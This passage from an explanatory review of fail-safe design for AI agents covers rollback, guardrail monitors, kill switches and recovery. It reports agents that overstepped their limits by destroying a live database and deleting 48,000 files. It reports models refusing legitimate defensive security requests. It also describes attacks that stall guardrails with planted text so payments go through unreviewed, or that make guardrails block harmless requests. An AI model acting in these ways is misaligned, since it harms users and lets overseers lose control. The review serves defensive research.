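Backups are a cruder fallback. If the shop takes 50 orders a minute and restores a backup that is 30 minutes old, it erases 1,500 orders. Restoring the backup does not refund the customers, so the shop has taken money for orders it has no record of. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same effect on a small scale when they undid an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but a row that somebody else had since added was lost. In a similar test with text files, restoring the saved copy erased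 a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions instead kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's.

In July 2026, an agent confused a live database with a test copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups restored only part of the data. Separate passwords help with this kind of mistake, because an agent that has only the test database's password cannot open the live one. Ordering the steps carefully does not help.

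### Transactional undo

A system often has to prepare an undo before it acts. Once an agent deletes a database, the system no longer has the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a design in which each reversible tool has three parts: the first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second performs the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. Tools that send mail or make payments have no such script, so the system holds their calls until all the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. The Black-Box Simplex design likewise requires a safe plan before each command.

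*Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) keeps reversible changes in a shadow copy and outward-facing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks. Atomix also holds back irreversible actions, but it lets the agent make reversible bookings immediately because the agent may need the real confirmation to continue. If a travel task fails, Atomix cancels the flight and hotel bookings in reverse order and discards the unsent email. Until then, the airline and hotel can see the bookings, and cancelling them may still cost money.

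Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with faults in 30 percent of tool calls. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Six other designs, including Saga-style compensation, completed between 0 and 7 percent. But a simpler method that returned to a checkpoint and replayed the work completed 16 of 30, and the two also tied on a larger set of 114 tasks. The evidence does not show that transactions recover from faults better than checkpoints do.

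Their advantage is with irreversible actions. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 messages it should have blocked and released all 500 valid ones. With 95 percent confidence, the leak rate under the test conditions is below about 0.6 percent. The result depends on developers classifying every tool correctly, and the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's ratings show that this is difficult.

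These methods are still uncommon. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, only 27 include any rollback mechanism.

### Guardrails that do not answer

A guardrail, the monitor in an agent's fail-safe layer, is a program that screens the agent's inputs or proposed actions and allows or blocks them. Simple guardrails look for forbidden words or commands. These are fast, but whether an action is dangerous often depends on context. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine cleanup or a disaster. Many developers therefore use a second language model as the guardrail, which makes the monitor as hard to verify as the agent.

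It also makes the monitor slow, so designers have to decide what happens if no verdict arrives in time. A system that fails open lets the action go ahead, and one that fails closed stops it. The F-16's ground-collision system fails open, but it has a pilot as backup, which an agent working alone does not.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed how an outsider can exploit a guardrail whether it fails open or fails closed. They placed text on web pages that made the guardrail reason at extreme length. On a test shopping site, the average check time rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. They set a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the system failed open, 10 checks timed out during one 11-step purchase, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

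The agent completed five of ten tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed six when the system failed open and three when it failed closed. These differences could be due to chance, but the unreviewed payment and the blocked actions are direct evidence of the problem. In a test with several agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, and agents that shared the guardrail waited about two minutes for their own checks. A standard filter for malicious text missed the attack, and stronger reasoning models produced longer loops because they followed the planted text more closely.

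The default for missing answers does not help when a guardrail returns a wrong answer promptly. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes texts of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, block more than 97 percent of harmless requests. The attacker needs access to the guardrail's parameters, which are public for this model, and a way to insert the text into the template that a user's software adds to every request. A single change to the template can then shut that user out. The same study reports that fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples made it refuse 78 percent of requests.

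Deciding whether an agent should continue or stop when a guardrail fails is easier if the default can differ by action. If the guardrail times out while an agent is searching a shop, the agent can usually continue, but if it times out before a payment, the system should stop. An attacker who causes the timeout could then still prevent the purchase but could not get an unreviewed payment through. Reading can also cause harm, because an agent that has read private data may leak it in a later web request. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore asks for approval before any call that could send data to an unapproved destination.

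In a replay of 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, this rule flagged the relevant action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. A rule that only separated reading from writing flagged 18. The other 11 were caught only because this rule treats a web visit as a possible leak. Both rules required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would have to answer nearly 16,000 requests, and its staff could fall behind, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

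### Refusals that hinder defenders

Safeguards also activate unnecessarily when nobody is attacking them. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests to language models from students defending live computer systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of all requests, including 43.8 percent of those for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis. They refused no requests for help reading logs, which involves few words associated with attacks. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

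Telling the model that the work was authorised increased refusals, which fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent when the researchers removed such statements. An attacker can type the same words, so a model has good reason to ignore a claim of authorisation, but not to treat it as a sign of danger. Campbell recommends that the surrounding system supply the authorisation, which it could do by checking the user's account. The requests all come from one student competition, so the percentages may not apply to professional security teams.

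### Detecting trouble and recovering from it

Even a correct and timely alarm is useful only if the agent can recover. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) measured detection and recovery separately. The agent it tested answered questions by searching for documents over 30 steps. From the fifth step, the search tool returned genuine documents for the wrong question. A monitor compared each document with what the agent's working state predicted, and raised an alarm when the average mismatch over three steps was unusually large.

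It detected the problem in 79 percent of 120 runs, after an average of about eight steps. The agent recovered in only 3 percent of the detected cases, or about three runs. "Recovered" here means that the mismatch returned to a low level, not that the agent gave the right answer.

The recovery procedure had three parts: switching to another way of getting evidence, giving new evidence less weight, and returning to an earlier state. No run recovered without the first part. A drone has the same difficulty when its fallback reads the falsified sensor. Removing the reduced weighting raised the recovery rate to 19 percent, and removing the rollback raised it to 11 percent. These rates are uncertain because so few runs recovered, but they don't support the idea that adding recovery mechanisms always helps. An agent with no recovery procedure triggered the alarm in only 7 percent of runs, because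 it adapted to the wrong documents until they no longer looked surprising.

### Automatic shutdown

In 2026, several companies announced ways to stop agents. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a rule for the most serious alerts in its own research. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule fails closed, but the activity may continue for up to 30 minutes before it is paused. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

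In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a monitor for customers' agents that automatically stops suspicious activity. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running tasks.

Other products let a company cut off its own agents. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can halt anything from one request to a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials that the agent needs. According to Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (2026), Nvidia's Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary. CrowdStrike's switch cuts an agent off from its language model. Its controls over devices, cloud systems and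 identities are still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

A shutdown needs to be fast when an agent can wipe a database in nine seconds, but a fast stop can leave a migration half finished. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that organisations need a plan for the disruption a shutdown causes. The plan has to include credentials for the fallback, because if the switch blocks the only account that can issue refunds or cancel bookings, the fallback cannot compensate for what the agent has already done.

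### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

Software agents can use the same basic design as vehicles, including a fallback that can be much simpler than the primary controller. For example, a script can restore a saved file without understanding its contents. Limits on an agent must also be enforced by physical or technical means. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, stress that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. Cross reports that the agent that deleted 48,000 files had been explicitly told to change only a test copy. A link between folders led it to the real files, and its permissions allowed it to delete them.

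The comparison fails when engineers try to calculate the latest safe moment to switch. The braking car obeys known equations of motion, but no agreed equations describe how an agent and the systems around it will change after its next command. The model's state would have to include the contents of every connected database and what other people have already read. Without such a model, nobody can compute a recoverable set for the agent or prove that a switching rule keeps the agent inside it. Although Or uses the language of control theory, the result is described there as a conceptual abstraction. Engineers therefore have to set thresholds for agents by testing, and the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare real failures are.

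Software has one advantage over a car because engineers can build a small area where they know every action is reversible, such as a shadow copy with saved versions that the agent cannot delete. A failed attempt there does no damage, as in Sha's sorting example. This protection does not cover a payment, message or deletion that reaches a system outside that area. The monitor has to decide whether to allow such an action before the agent takes it, because switching to a fallback afterwards cannot undo it.
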